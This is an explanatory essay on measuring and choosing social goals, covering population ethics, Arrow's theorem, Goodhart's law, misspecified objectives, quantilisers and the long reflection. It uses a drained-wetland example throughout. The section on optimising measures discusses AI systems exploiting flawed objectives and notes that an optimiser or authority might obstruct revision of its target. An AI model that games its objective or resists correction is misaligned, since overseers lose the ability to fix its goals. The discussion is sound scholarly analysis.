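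- A slight gain for one person does not outweigh large losses for a great many others.
- A slight loss for one well-off person can be worth accepting to bring enough worse-off people up to nearly the same level.
- Adding a large number of wretched lives is no better than adding lives worth living, however many.
- Adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding many wretched lives along with any number of lives barely worth living.

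Anyone with a complete theory must therefore reject something that looks obvious. The theorem doesn't affect easy comparisons, such as judging that 10,000 people at 80 are better off than the same number at 20. Some philosophers think we should accept the repugnant conclusion. *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh, Tännsjö and colleagues, 2021), written by 29 researchers, argues that a theory can be adequate even if it implies that conclusion.

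### Combining people's rankings

The authority might ask residents to rank the options instead of scoring lives. Suppose the options are to drain the wetland, graze it or keep it wild. Farmers rank them drain, graze, wild; townspeople rank them graze, wild, drain; and fishers rank them wild, drain, graze. If the groups are equal in size, two-thirds of residents prefer draining to grazing, two-thirds prefer grazing to keeping it wild, and two-thirds prefer keeping it wild to draining, so each option loses a majority vote to one of the others.

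The American economist Kenneth Arrow showed in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that this problem extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options and a finite number of people, no rule for turning individual rankings into a consistent group ranking can meet all four of these conditions: it works for every possible set of rankings; it ranks one option above another whenever everyone does; it orders any two options based only on how people rank those two; and it doesn't let any one person always get their way.

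Few people want to give up unanimity or accept a dictator, but the other conditions can be relaxed. Rankings may follow a pattern that makes circles impossible. For example, if the only issue is how many hectares to drain, and each resident likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, the median resident's favourite beats every other amount in a majority vote. Alternatively, the authority could give two points for a first place and one for a second. This always yields a ranking, but moving a third option up or down some people's lists can reverse the group's order of the other two. The authority could also leave some pairs of options unranked, but this risks giving many people a veto.

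Amartya Sen and others found that the most promising way around Arrow's result is to give the rule more information. Arrow's rule uses only the order of each person's preferences, so it cannot distinguish a farmer's mild preference from a fisher's ruin. If the authority could compare gains and losses between people, it could add them up and meet Arrow's other demands. This requires measuring strength of feeling on a common scale rather than a private one, so that a fisher's 7 means the same as a farmer's 7. The Global Flourishing Study shows how hard this is to establish. VanderWeele and colleagues checked whether Japan's low scores merely reflect a habit of choosing the middle of a scale, and found similar results with yes-or-no questions. They still do not treat scores from different countries as equivalent.

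The UN group has a similar problem, with indicators instead of voters. One policy might score best on healthy life expectancy, another on household income and a third on biodiversity. These indicators have different units, so they can't be combined until someone decides how much weight to give each one.

### People who do not exist yet

Asking residents also leaves out future generations, and present choices affect who will be born. Draining the wetland changes who finds work in the valley, who meets whom and when they have children. If a couple conceives a month later, they have a different child. Two centuries after the drainage, hardly anyone alive would have been born if the wetland had not been drained.

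This creates what Parfit called the *non-identity problem*. A resident in year 200 may have floods in the cellar and no fish in the river, but if her life is worth living, she can't say that the drainage left her worse off, because without it she would not have been born. Parfit thought the choice could be bad even though it was worse for nobody in particular. He argued that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than the people who would have lived instead. This principle doesn't cover cases where the drainage also changes how many people live in the valley, and there the authority faces Arrhenius's theorem again.

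Present choices also shape what future people will want. The biologist Daniel Pauly (1995) described how each generation of fisheries scientists took the stocks of its own youth as normal, and so saw a long decline as a small one. Children who grow up beside drained fields may never miss the herons. Suppose residents who know the wetland want it and get 80 per cent of what they want from life, while those who grow up without it want shops and speedboats and get 90 per cent. The future without the wetland scores higher on satisfied desire, but partly because the authority removed the birds before these later residents could learn to love them, and it could raise the score further by teaching children to want very little.

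Hedonists face much the same difficulty with people who are easy to please. A desire theorist can respond by counting only informed desires, those that people would have if they knew both ways of life. But someone raised on the river and someone raised on the fields might study the same facts and still want different things. An objective list theorist can call a future of cheerful people with narrow lives bad, but only by judging those people by the tastes of whoever wrote the list. A list drawn up by a town council in 1826 would probably have included piety and left out votes for women. The authority cannot stay neutral either, because keeping the wetland shapes what people want, just as draining it does.

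### Policies that suit nearly every view

Decision-makers may not need to settle all this if the rival views support the same actions. The environmental philosopher Bryan Norton argued in *Toward Unity among Environmentalists* (1991) that people who value nature only for human use and people who value it for itself will largely support the same policies, provided the first group takes a broad and long enough view of human interests. Keeping a toxic chemical out of the river is an example. It protects drinking water, spares fish from poisoning, helps the reeds and keeps the ecosystem intact. It also makes people healthier, which is good for them on all three theories of wellbeing, whoever they turn out to be.

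The coypu are a harder case for Norton's argument. Far-sighted humanists and followers of Leopold can agree to kill them, but people who object to killing sentient animals may not. His argument is better at uniting ecologists and economists than at uniting either group with defenders of individual animals. A flood wall creates a different conflict, because it protects the town but may dry out the wetland, as a drain would, by cutting the river off from its flood plain.

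People who agree that a policy is good may still disagree about how much to spend on it. A programme that lowers the risk of human extinction this century by one in 10,000 would save 800,000 lives on average, counting only the 8 billion or so people alive now. If another 100 billion people would live later, someone who counts them too would add 10 million lives to that figure and pay more than 13 times as much for the programme, leaving less money for the river.

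## What goes wrong when a system optimises a measure of wellbeing?

An authority that has settled on a view of thriving still has to turn it into numbers its staff can act on. These numbers will always leave something out, as the flourishing index leaves out herons. The omissions do little harm while researchers use the numbers only to describe the valley, but they start to cause trouble when officials use the numbers to choose plans, set budgets and decide promotions.

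### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical patterns tend to collapse when policymakers try to use them "for control purposes". Most people now know *Goodhart's law* in a blunter form, that a measure stops measuring well once people start aiming at it. Neither version explains how the collapse happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms, which often occur together but call for different remedies.

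In the *regressional* variant, the measure equals the goal plus random error, so choosing the highest scores partly selects for luck. The economists Thomas Kane and Douglas Staiger showed in 2002 that small schools are overrepresented at both the top and the bottom of school rankings, because a few pupils can shift a small school's average. A ministry can correct for this by shrinking each score towards the average. If true quality has variance V, the error has variance E, and both follow a bell curve, the best estimate for a school that scores M points above average is that it is M × V/(V + E) points better than average. A small school that scores 20 points above average, with E three times V, is probably about 5 points better than average, while a large school that scores 15 above, with E a third of V, is probably about 11 points better. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that no inexact measure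 can avoid this effect, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest variant to deal with, because this kind of correction is available.

The correction is less reliable when very large errors are fairly common, because the top scores may then come mostly from error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the damage depends on how often the measure and the goal differ hugely. They call Goodhart's law weak when optimising the measure further doesn't help the goal, and strong when it harms the goal.

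In the *extremal* variant, the measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. A health service might judge clinics by the share of the day their doctors are busy. Raising that share from 50 to 80 per cent makes better use of public money. But if patients arrive at random and consultations vary randomly in length, the average wait for a single doctor is ρ/(1 − ρ) consultations, where ρ is the share. The average wait is 1 consultation at 50 per cent, 4 at 80 per cent and 49 at 98 per cent.

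In the *causal* variant, the people who rely on a measure break its link with the goal by their own actions. The valley authority might notice that healthy rivers have many young fish and, in good faith, release thousands from a hatchery. The count would rise, but the river would be no healthier.

If it released the fish to impress the ministry, that would be the *adversarial* variant, in which people with other aims exploit the measure. The usual example is a colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them, though Manheim and Garrabrant call this only a "supposed" event. English emergency care provides a documented case. In the early 2000s the government told ambulance services to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and published ratings of their performance. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood (2006) report in *What's Measured Is What Matters* that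 inspectors found about a third of the services had altered response times to bring them under eight minutes. Hospitals had a target of dealing with emergency patients within four hours, and some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident of meeting it. Reported performance improved greatly, and some of the improvement was probably real, but the government had no reliable way to tell how much.

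### Leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out how much damage a measure can do when it omits something people value, which the mechanisms above don't show. In the paper's model, a person gives a robot an objective, but an authority with a fixed charter could take the robot's place.

The world in the model has *L* attributes that people value, and more of each is always better. Increasing any attribute uses more of a limited stock of resources, and no attribute can fall below a certain minimum. The robot's measure covers only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is less than *L*, and rises whenever one of those rises. The robot keeps raising the measure until it can go no higher, and the measure is its only connection to what people value.

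Theorem 1 states that if this process settles down, every attribute missing from the measure ends at its minimum. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the measure covers, and score higher, so it would not have stopped there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this result may not be bad, since people might care so little about the missing attribute that they would gladly trade all of it away.

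To see when optimising a measure is bad, suppose the valley has 30 units of resources to divide among income, health and the wetland. Let true value be the sum of the natural logarithms of the three amounts, so that halving any amount, whether from 20 to 10 or from 2 to 1, lowers true value by 0.69. The ministry's measure is the same sum without the wetland. The last unit of wetland is too wet to drain, so the wetland's minimum is 1.

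The authority starts with 5 units of income, 5 of health and 20 of wetland, and converts wetland evenly into the other two. At first this raises true value, from 6.21 to its maximum of 6.91 when there are 10 units of each. But draining more wetland still raises the measure, so the authority continues. By the time 2.7 units of wetland remain, the whole gain in true value has been lost. The measure is highest at 14.5 units of income, 14.5 of health and 1 of wetland, where true value has fallen to 5.35.

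How bad this gets depends on how much people lose when the wetland is almost gone. The last row of the table shows the result if the authority can shrink the wetland to 0.01. The last two columns replace the logarithms in true value with square roots or a plain sum.

| Income, health, wetland | Ministry's measure | True value (logarithms) | True value (square roots) | True value (plain sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
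| 5, 5, 20 | 3.22 | 6.21 | 8.94 | 30 |
| 10, 10, 10 | 4.61 | 6.91 | 9.49 | 30 |
| 14.5, 14.5, 1 | 5.35 | 5.35 | 8.62 | 30 |
| 14.995, 14.995, 0.01 | 5.42 | 0.81 | 7.84 | 30 |

Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which optimising any incomplete measure will eventually bring true value down to any given level, however low. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. (Formally, the set of feasible states worth at least any given amount must be compact, which means that it has finite extent and includes its own boundary.) The second is that an attribute missing from the measure can fall far enough. Without the compactness condition, harm is no longer guaranteed. Diminishing returns help to satisfy that condition, because each further gain in income is worth less while each further loss of wetland hurts more.

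The valley with logarithms meets these conditions if the wetland can shrink towards nothing, although strictly the theorem then applies to the logarithms of the amounts, which can fall without limit. With square roots, losing the whole wetland does limited harm. With a plain sum, it does no harm overall, because extra income and health fully make up for it. The theorem's worst case therefore depends on a value judgment about whether any amount of income and health could compensate for losing the wetland. Someone who values the wetland only for its fish might say yes, while a follower of Aldo Leopold would probably say no.

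The model also omits much of what restrains real institutions. Some officials fish at weekends, residents complain, and few authorities push anything to its maximum. These restraints weaken as an institution gets better at pursuing its target and depends less on people who might object.

### Complete measures can fail too

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that adding the wetland to the measure may not be enough, because a measure can include everything people value and still give the parts the wrong weights. A state is efficient if nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. They prove that when the possible states are bounded, some measure that rises with every attribute will lead to disaster if and only if at least one efficient state is disastrous.

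In the valley, every division that uses all 30 units is efficient. That includes 28 units of income with 1 each of health and wetland, which has a true value of only 3.33. A measure that gave income enough weight would lead the authority to choose that division. Smaller mistakes do much less harm. If the ministry adds the logarithm of the wetland to its measure at half the proper weight, the authority stops at 12 units of income, 12 of health and 6 of wetland, where true value is 6.76. At a fifth of the proper weight, true value ends up slightly higher than it started. Below about 7 per cent of the proper weight, the authority drains the wetland to the minimum, as it would if the ministry had left the wetland out of the measure.

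Cross and colleagues also consider measures that agree with human judgment almost everywhere. Suppose a program controls two railway switches, which together have four possible settings. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth at 0 because it causes a crash. A measure could match the first three values but give the crash a value of 1, which would lead a powerful optimiser to choose it. If people regard no setting as perfect, only a measure that is right about every setting rules this out, and a junction with 20 switches has more than a million settings. When states vary continuously, a measure could match human judgment nearly everywhere and still have a narrow spike that ranks the worst state highest.

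These theorems prove that disastrous measures exist, but not that anyone is likely to choose one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the spiked measure as unnatural and expecting that the most natural measures to pass a strict test would match human values well. Estimating the danger would require knowing how likely each faulty measure is to arise, which their model does not include.

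Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study objectives that a designer fixes in advance and that judge only outcomes, not the actions that produce them. They define a catastrophe as a result worse than some threshold, which they set no higher than what aimless behaviour would achieve. They prove that, to avoid catastrophe, an objective must contain at least D/p bits of information about what people value. Here p is the highest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any single outcome, and D grows as good outcomes become rarer.

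Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement is prohibitive, but this depends heavily on the numbers assumed. In the simplest version of their model, if one outcome in 100 is safe and any particular outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, an objective that leads to safety half the time needs at least 2.3 billion bits. That is about 0.3 gigabytes, which is not a large file. They reach far larger amounts by supposing that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a designer would have to list millions or billions of outcomes in case some proved unattainable.

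The theorem also assumes that nothing about the value of one outcome can be inferred from the value of another. In the valley, the authority could learn that 10 units of wetland is a good amount and still know nothing about the value of 9.9 units. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes together, and argue that the requirement would still be huge, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work.

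A more encouraging result of theirs, which they call Goldilocks' law, is that even an objective that contains little information can do some good if the optimiser does not push it too hard. In the valley, for instance, true value rises for the first 10 units of drainage and falls only after that. They also note that most known cases of AI systems exploiting a flawed objective have been harmless, and that designers can usually fix the objective afterwards.

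### Return on Flourishing

Some researchers want to make wellbeing itself the target. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose scoring societies, firms and AI systems on six dimensions: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. They multiply each score by a weight and add the results to get a total, *F*. The *Return on Flourishing* of a project is the change in *F* divided by the resources the project uses:

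Return on Flourishing = (*F*ₜ₊₁ − *F*ₜ)/*C*ₜ

They also suggest giving AI systems an objective that combines *F* with a conventional aim such as profit, and shifting the weight towards *F* as advanced AI makes goods abundant.

The proposal's planetary dimension would include the wetland, which corrects the most obvious omission. Its indicators could still miss something important within a dimension, and choosing the weights raises the problem that Cross and colleagues describe. Adding up the scores makes this problem worse. Suppose the valley's measure is 0.4 times income plus 0.35 times health plus 0.25 times wetland, and each score rises in proportion to the units spent. Each unit spent on income then adds the most to the measure, so the authority puts everything it can into income and ends with 28 units there and 1 each for health and the wetland. True value falls to 3.33, which is lower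 than when the ministry ignored the wetland. Scores with diminishing returns would make the outcome less extreme, but the formula does not require them.

Multiplying the scores would be safer than adding them. Ruan and colleagues approvingly cite a benchmark for AI models that uses a geometric mean, in which a very low score on one dimension pulls down the whole result. With the same three weights, this would lead the authority to 12, 10.5 and 7.5, where true value is 6.85, close to the best possible.

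Dividing by cost can also favour small projects. Raising *F* by 2 at a cost of 1 gives a higher return than raising it by 30 at a cost of 20, so an authority that simply maximised the ratio would choose the smaller project and give up most of the benefit. The formula compares only one period with the next, so it could record the loss of wetland as soon as the authority drained it, but not the floods that would follow 20 years later.

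Ruan and colleagues anticipate some of these objections. They say that Return on Flourishing should not be used alone as a single number to maximise, that nobody has tested it in the field, and that its weights have no empirical basis yet. In their view, organisations should normally approve a project only if its return is positive, no important dimension falls below an agreed threshold, no affected group suffers an unacceptable loss, the result holds up under other weights and time horizons, and no feasible alternative does better. In their example, an imaginary firm uses AI to raise output by 15 per cent, but its workers lose autonomy and financial security, so the firm would have to redesign the project before expanding it.

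In the valley, these thresholds would provide most of the protection. If no score may fall below 8, even the badly behaved weighted sum leads to scores of 14, 8 and 8, where true value is 6.80. The formula then matters mainly for choosing among plans that already meet the limits. In a companion paper, *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) argues that gains elsewhere cannot make up for losses beyond certain critical thresholds. She also holds that people should make the value choices, including who benefits and over what period, before anyone turns them into equations.

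### Making a measure safer to use

Adding measures helps when they cover something important that was missing, and the valley suggests that even rough weights can be good enough. But each new indicator costs money to collect and gives people another number to game, and no list can include harms nobody has thought of yet.

Hard limits can protect things that are difficult to weigh against one another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot leaves every missing attribute exactly as it was, any rise in a suitable measure is a real gain. In the valley this would keep all 20 units of wetland but prevent any improvement, because income and health already share the other 10 units in the best way. A minimum is more flexible. If the authority may not go below 5 units of wetland, it ends with a true value of 6.66, and any minimum between about 2.7 and 20 leaves the valley better off than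 at the start, so the people who set the limit don't need to know the ideal amount.

They do need to know what to protect, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that it is hard to hold constant a large and partly unknown set of attributes. A limit also relies on its own measure. If the rule protects hectares of wetland, the authority could keep every hectare and let the water turn foul. The English ambulance target was such a limit, and it gave services a reason to falsify records of calls that had just missed it.

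Aiming for a good enough score, rather than the highest, reduces the pressure on a measure. Cross and colleagues recommend studying *quantilisers*, an idea from the AI researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantiliser chooses at random from the best-scoring fraction of plans instead of taking the top one. If one ordinary plan in 10,000 is disastrous, choosing from the top tenth raises the risk to at most one in 1,000, even if every disastrous plan scores well.

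This works less well when high scores come from doing harm. Suppose the authority's plans are spread evenly across wetland sizes from 1 to 20 units, with the rest split equally between income and health. The highest-scoring plans keep the least wetland. If the authority chooses at random from the top half, it has about an 82 per cent chance of improving on the starting point, but if it chooses from the top tenth, the chance is about 12 per cent. The authority therefore needs to know roughly how high a score it can safely aim for, and it can't work that out from the measure.

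Regularly revising the target deals with measures that start out right and later become wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest measuring whichever attributes currently matter most, those where a little more resource would add the most true value. At the valley's starting point, another unit of income or health is worth four times as much as another unit of wetland, so the ministry is right to leave the wetland out. At 10 units each, all three matter equally and the authority should stop. If it overshoots, another unit of wetland becomes worth the most, and the ministry should add wetland to the measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that combining revision with hard limits can lead to the best outcome. At each review, the optimiser would trade off only the attributes that matter most and least, and leave the rest unchanged.

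These guarantees hold only if the people who revise the target see the true state of the world and act before it changes much. If the valley's officials learn the wetland's condition 20 years late, they won't know that it has shrunk to 10 units until 20 years after the authority should have stopped draining it. To keep the wetland above 2.7 units during those 20 years, the authority could drain no more than about 0.37 units a year, so draining the first 10 units would take at least 27 years. The authority could drain faster if officials had early signs of damage.

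The optimiser must also not obstruct the revision. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell mention this condition for the robot, but an authority could break it too. Its managers' bonuses might depend on the old measure, and they would probably know more about the river than the ministry officials who wanted to change it.

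## Must the goal be settled before such a system is built?

Whoever revises the valley authority's target needs some idea of what it should achieve, but the residents disagree about what makes a life go well and whether coypu count. Philosophers are unlikely to settle either question before the authority has to set its next budget. A wrong choice could also lead to *lock-in*, where a goal or arrangement becomes very hard for later people to change. This would happen if the authority built a suburb on the drained wetland. One response is to work out the right goal before building the system. Others are to postpone irreversible choices while people think, to aim for a society that is well placed to choose, or to have a machine work out what people would want if they knew more.

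### Building towards an ideal

Reformers have been designing ideal societies since Plato described a perfect city in the *Republic*. The philosopher Karl Popper, their best-known critic, summarized their reasoning fairly in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). In their view, acting rationally means having an aim, so a rational politician needs a picture of the ideal state before taking any practical step.

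This reasoning is strongest when small improvements lead away from the best result. Suppose the valley's town stands on a flood plain. Raising the flood wall costs 5 million every ten years, while moving the town uphill would cost 60 million once. Raising the wall is always cheaper over the next decade, so an authority that plans only one decade ahead will keep doing it. After 200 years it will have spent 100 million, and the town behind the wall will probably be larger and harder to move. An authority that knew where it wanted the town to end up would move it now.

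Popper replied that nobody has a rational method for deciding what the ideal society is, so people who disagree about it end up settling it by force. Rebuilding a whole society takes decades and upsets many people, and the rulers have to ignore most complaints to finish the job, even though complaints are how they find out that a plan isn't working. If they change everything at once, they can't tell which change did the harm. The next generation may also prefer a different ideal, and then the first generation's sacrifices were for nothing.

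Popper recommended *piecemeal social engineering* instead, in which reformers look for the worst evils, change one institution at a time and watch for unwanted results. People agree more readily that hunger is bad than on what a perfect society would be like, and a failed insurance scheme does less damage than a failed attempt to redesign a whole society. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* traces this approach to his wish for public life to share the critical spirit of natural science. Afisi (2020), in *Re-echoing the Conservatism in Karl Popper's Piecemeal Engineering*, stresses that Popper valued bold theories but wanted cautious action. He did not object to reformers having an ideal, so he might have accepted moving the town if the authority moved one street first and asked the residents about the result.

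Like Lindblom's small steps, this method relies on people who can complain. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that women, workers and victims of racial discrimination won rights partly by protesting and striking, which chickens cannot do.

### Thinking first and acting later

The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that humanity has a one in six chance of suffering an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years, meaning extinction or some other permanent destruction of its potential. According to the summary in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Precipice*, he wants humanity to remove most of that risk and then enter a *long reflection*, a period for working out what kind of future would be best. Until they had an answer, people would avoid irreversible projects such as settling other star systems. The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy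 bad idea*, collected supporters' suggestions for how long this period might last. Ord wrote of centuries or more, others of tens of thousands of years, and the philosopher William MacAskill, who developed the idea with Ord, of perhaps a million years.

Ord has good reason to put safety first. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have about a one in 80 million chance of lasting 10,000 years. To have a 90 per cent chance, it would need to cut the risk to about one in 1,000 per century and keep it there.

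### A good place to choose from

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader aim. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he defines *viatopia* as a halfway stage at which a society is on course for a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. He compares it to a teenager's education, which is useful even if the teenager has no idea what career to choose. A viatopia might have material abundance, scientific knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe and ways to avoid war. It would also keep many futures possible, encourage people to examine their values, and let better arguments win over time.

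Utopians aim at an end state, which MacAskill thinks later generations would probably find abhorrent. He also thinks Popper's approach of dealing with the most urgent problem is not enough when several enormous problems arrive together. His example is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at everything. A society that expects it soon has to choose between speeding up, to cure diseases earlier, and slowing down, to become safer and wiser first. Popper's approach gives little guidance here because both choices address urgent problems.

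Viatopia also requires more than survival. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* supposes that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the century, and that a surviving humanity would achieve 10 per cent of the value of the best feasible future. The expected value is then 8 per cent of the best. Making survival certain would raise it to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 points. Making the future as good as possible, with the same chance of survival, would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. MacAskill accepts that nobody yet knows how much people can do to achieve the larger gain.

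The calculation assumes that the 10 per cent is about right. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that even a rich and free society might not do much better, though many people would expect it to. The paper describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people on a restored Earth and beyond, and lists ways it could still go badly wrong. For instance, its people might mistreat conscious computer programs or misunderstand what wellbeing is. Often no choice is safe on every moral view. Some environmentalists would regard settling the galaxy as a catastrophe, while someone who wants as many good lives as possible would say the same of leaving it empty.

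Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate how one flaw can spoil a future by treating its value as the product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. Suppose there are five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but their product averages only 0.03. One future in 1,000 scores above 0.48, and fewer than 2 per cent score above 0.24.

These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The model treats the factors as independent, but a society that gets one thing right may be more likely to get the others right. If all five always rose and fell together, the average product would be 0.17, and about 13 per cent of futures would reach half the value of the best. If the right method is to average the factors rather than multiply them, a single flaw could lower the total by at most a fifth.

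Moorhouse and MacAskill also measure value by the gambles it would justify. If common-sense utopia is worth less than half as much as the best feasible future, then an even chance of the best future or extinction is better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. On moral views that value each extra galaxy of good lives as much as the last, common-sense utopia is worth far less than half, because humanity could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies. Many people would still refuse the gamble, which suggests that they think there is a limit to how good a future can be. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that most views with such a limit are demanding in another way, because a tiny proportion of misery in a vast civilisation can cancel much of the good. They don't think that falling short makes a future bleak. A comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* gives the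 example of our own world with all the harm and pain removed, which might still achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible.

### What people would want if they knew more

Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that Fred's *volition* is for box B, because Fred would have asked for it if he had known. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent machine apply the same reasoning to all of humanity. It would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It would then act where those predicted wishes agreed, which is what he meant by *coherent extrapolated volition*.

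The machine would keep track of three problems. *Spread* is uncertainty about what someone would want. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred would complain whether or not he got a banana. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as they are now, so a wish that Fred would accept after a short explanation is closer than one he could not understand at all. In Yudkowsky's first version of the rules, all three would weaken the machine's authority to make something happen much more than its authority to prevent something. A strong, clear objection from 10 per cent of people could outweigh a mild and muddled preference among 60 per cent. He soon decided that even these rules should be open to replacement. The machine would first work out what kind of system people would want on reflection, which might not be a machine.

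Yudkowsky did not think people should treat one another this way. He warned that a helpful friend should not go beyond what Fred would readily agree to, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to know Fred's volition while Fred protests. The valley authority therefore can't use the theory to overrule residents for their own good. The proposal depends on a machine that could predict human reflection far better than any official, and Yudkowsky did not claim to know how to build one.

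### Would people come to agree?

People who reflect for a long time may end up disagreeing more than when they began. *Convergence and Compromise* compares people who agree morally today to two walkers who have each gone 10 metres from the same spot. The walkers are still close together, but they may not be after 100 miles. A hedonist and a desire theorist will both pay for a clinic today, because health helps people to be happy and to get what they want. With enough technology, the hedonist might prefer beings in permanent bliss, who would have few desires to fulfil. Even two people who value only happiness would have to agree on which experiences are happiest and which kinds of mind should have them.

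The essay argues that disagreement is likely whether or not moral truths exist. If they do, people might discover them and still not act on them, just as many people believe they should give more to charity but don't. If there are no moral truths, people who start with different values and reflect in different ways have no particular reason to end up with the same values.

Yudkowsky was more hopeful because he thought many quarrels come from factual mistakes that a better-informed person would drop. He also thought that hatreds tend to cancel out while goodwill adds up, since hostile peoples want opposite things but the people on each side who care about everyone want much the same thing. If people's predicted wishes still conflicted, he thought the machine should leave the options open or shut down safely, and never force an answer. That would avoid a bad goal, but people would still have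 to find a good one some other way.

Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in trade. If most people want a pleasant life in this galaxy and a minority want to fill the other galaxies with as much happiness as possible, both can get nearly everything they want. In the valley, fishers might support a factory on dry ground in return for keeping the wetland. But trade favours those who have something to offer, and neither fish nor future residents can bargain. A group could also gain by threatening to do what others most hate. MacAskill now puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be.

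### Who runs the process, and by what rule?

A group that decides how humanity reflects could steer the result. Yudkowsky tried to limit this by giving the programmers no more say than anyone else. They could switch the machine off before it took irreversible action, but not adjust it to get an outcome they liked. If they rejected a result, they could try another version, but he suggested no more than three in total. Choosing among three results gives the programmers about 1.6 bits of influence (log₂ 3), compared with 4 bits for choosing among sixteen. He also considered a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But a judge might veto a better world, as an American from 1800 might if shown the year 2000 and horrified by interracial marriage, and a careless judge might approve a terrible one.

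The long reflection would need to stop every country and company from making certain irreversible choices, perhaps for thousands of years. Hanson objects that people would get used to this and come to think of it as ideal. If ending it required the support of 90% of the population, just over 10% could keep it going forever, which would be the kind of lock-in it was meant to prevent. Supporters could set an end date, but whoever enforced the reflection might have enough power to extend it.

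*Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that people who worry about the far future have paid too little attention to the classic arguments for markets and democracy. It contends that economics, law and political science make bad futures look less likely and complicate proposals such as viatopia and the long reflection. Competition among parties and firms makes it harder for one group to control how a society thinks. But voters and investors have little reason to look more than a few decades ahead, so existing institutions would need to change before they could plan well for the far future.

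Even an honest process can favour some goals from the start. Yudkowsky would begin with the wishes of living humans and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees. Someone who thinks chimpanzees have moral standing might object that humans alone should not make that decision. He accepted part of the point, writing that "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." But he argued that a rule that includes everyone could later be replaced by one that lets individuals go their own way, whereas a purely individual rule could never become collective. He also called it "a real possibility" that a majority would vote to exclude a minority.

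MacAskill's list has a similar bias. He presents abundance and technology as useful whatever a society's aims, but a religious community that believes modern technology destroys virtue would not want more of it. Critics of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, say it presupposes space settlement and the technological enhancement of human beings. *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* replies that the long reflection is meant to decide such questions, and that its supporters would hold off on enhancement in the meantime. But waiting also favors one side, because it gives those who oppose enhancement what they want for as long as it lasts.

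### What waiting costs

*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* criticises the plan for holding back progress. About 60 million people die each year. If a pause delayed treatments that could have saved some of them, those people would gain nothing from their descendants' wiser decisions. A pause on only irreversible projects could let most medicine continue, but a treatment that stopped ageing might change society permanently and so be paused too.

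Delay does much less harm in the view of someone who gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions of years. This supports waiting only if waiting makes humanity safer. A pause that left humanity on one planet with the same weapons might make it less safe.

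### Goals that look safe for now

People who can't agree on a final goal often propose provisional ones. In an online comment, Charbel Raphael suggests that organisations building superintelligence should commit to keeping options open, spreading power and making sure systems remain reversible. Other lists include survival, diversity and the capacity to correct errors. These goals are useful to people with very different aims. People have to survive to be able to change their minds, and a society that has tried only one way of living has little to compare it with. People also need to be able to notice a mistaken choice and undo it.

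Such goals can still conflict. MacAskill wants a viatopia to keep a wide variety of futures possible, but also to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn its institutions. The more firmly a society protects its way of making decisions, the harder it is to fix faults in that process.

*Reflecting on the Long Reflection* raises a case where survival and reversibility conflict more sharply. Ending the danger of nuclear war might require a world government, which could be very hard to undo. Suppose that without one, nuclear war has a 0.1 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year, or about 9.5 per cent over a century. A world government that controlled all nuclear weapons might cut this to 1 per cent over the century, but it might also become a tyranny that nobody could remove. If such a tyranny would be as bad as the war, the world government is the safer choice when the chance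 of tyranny is 5 per cent, for a total risk of about 6 per cent, but not when it is 10 per cent. Nobody has good evidence for any of these numbers. Countries could make the arrangement reversible by keeping the right to leave, but then a country that wanted nuclear weapons could leave and build them.

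## What designs for whole societies have been proposed?

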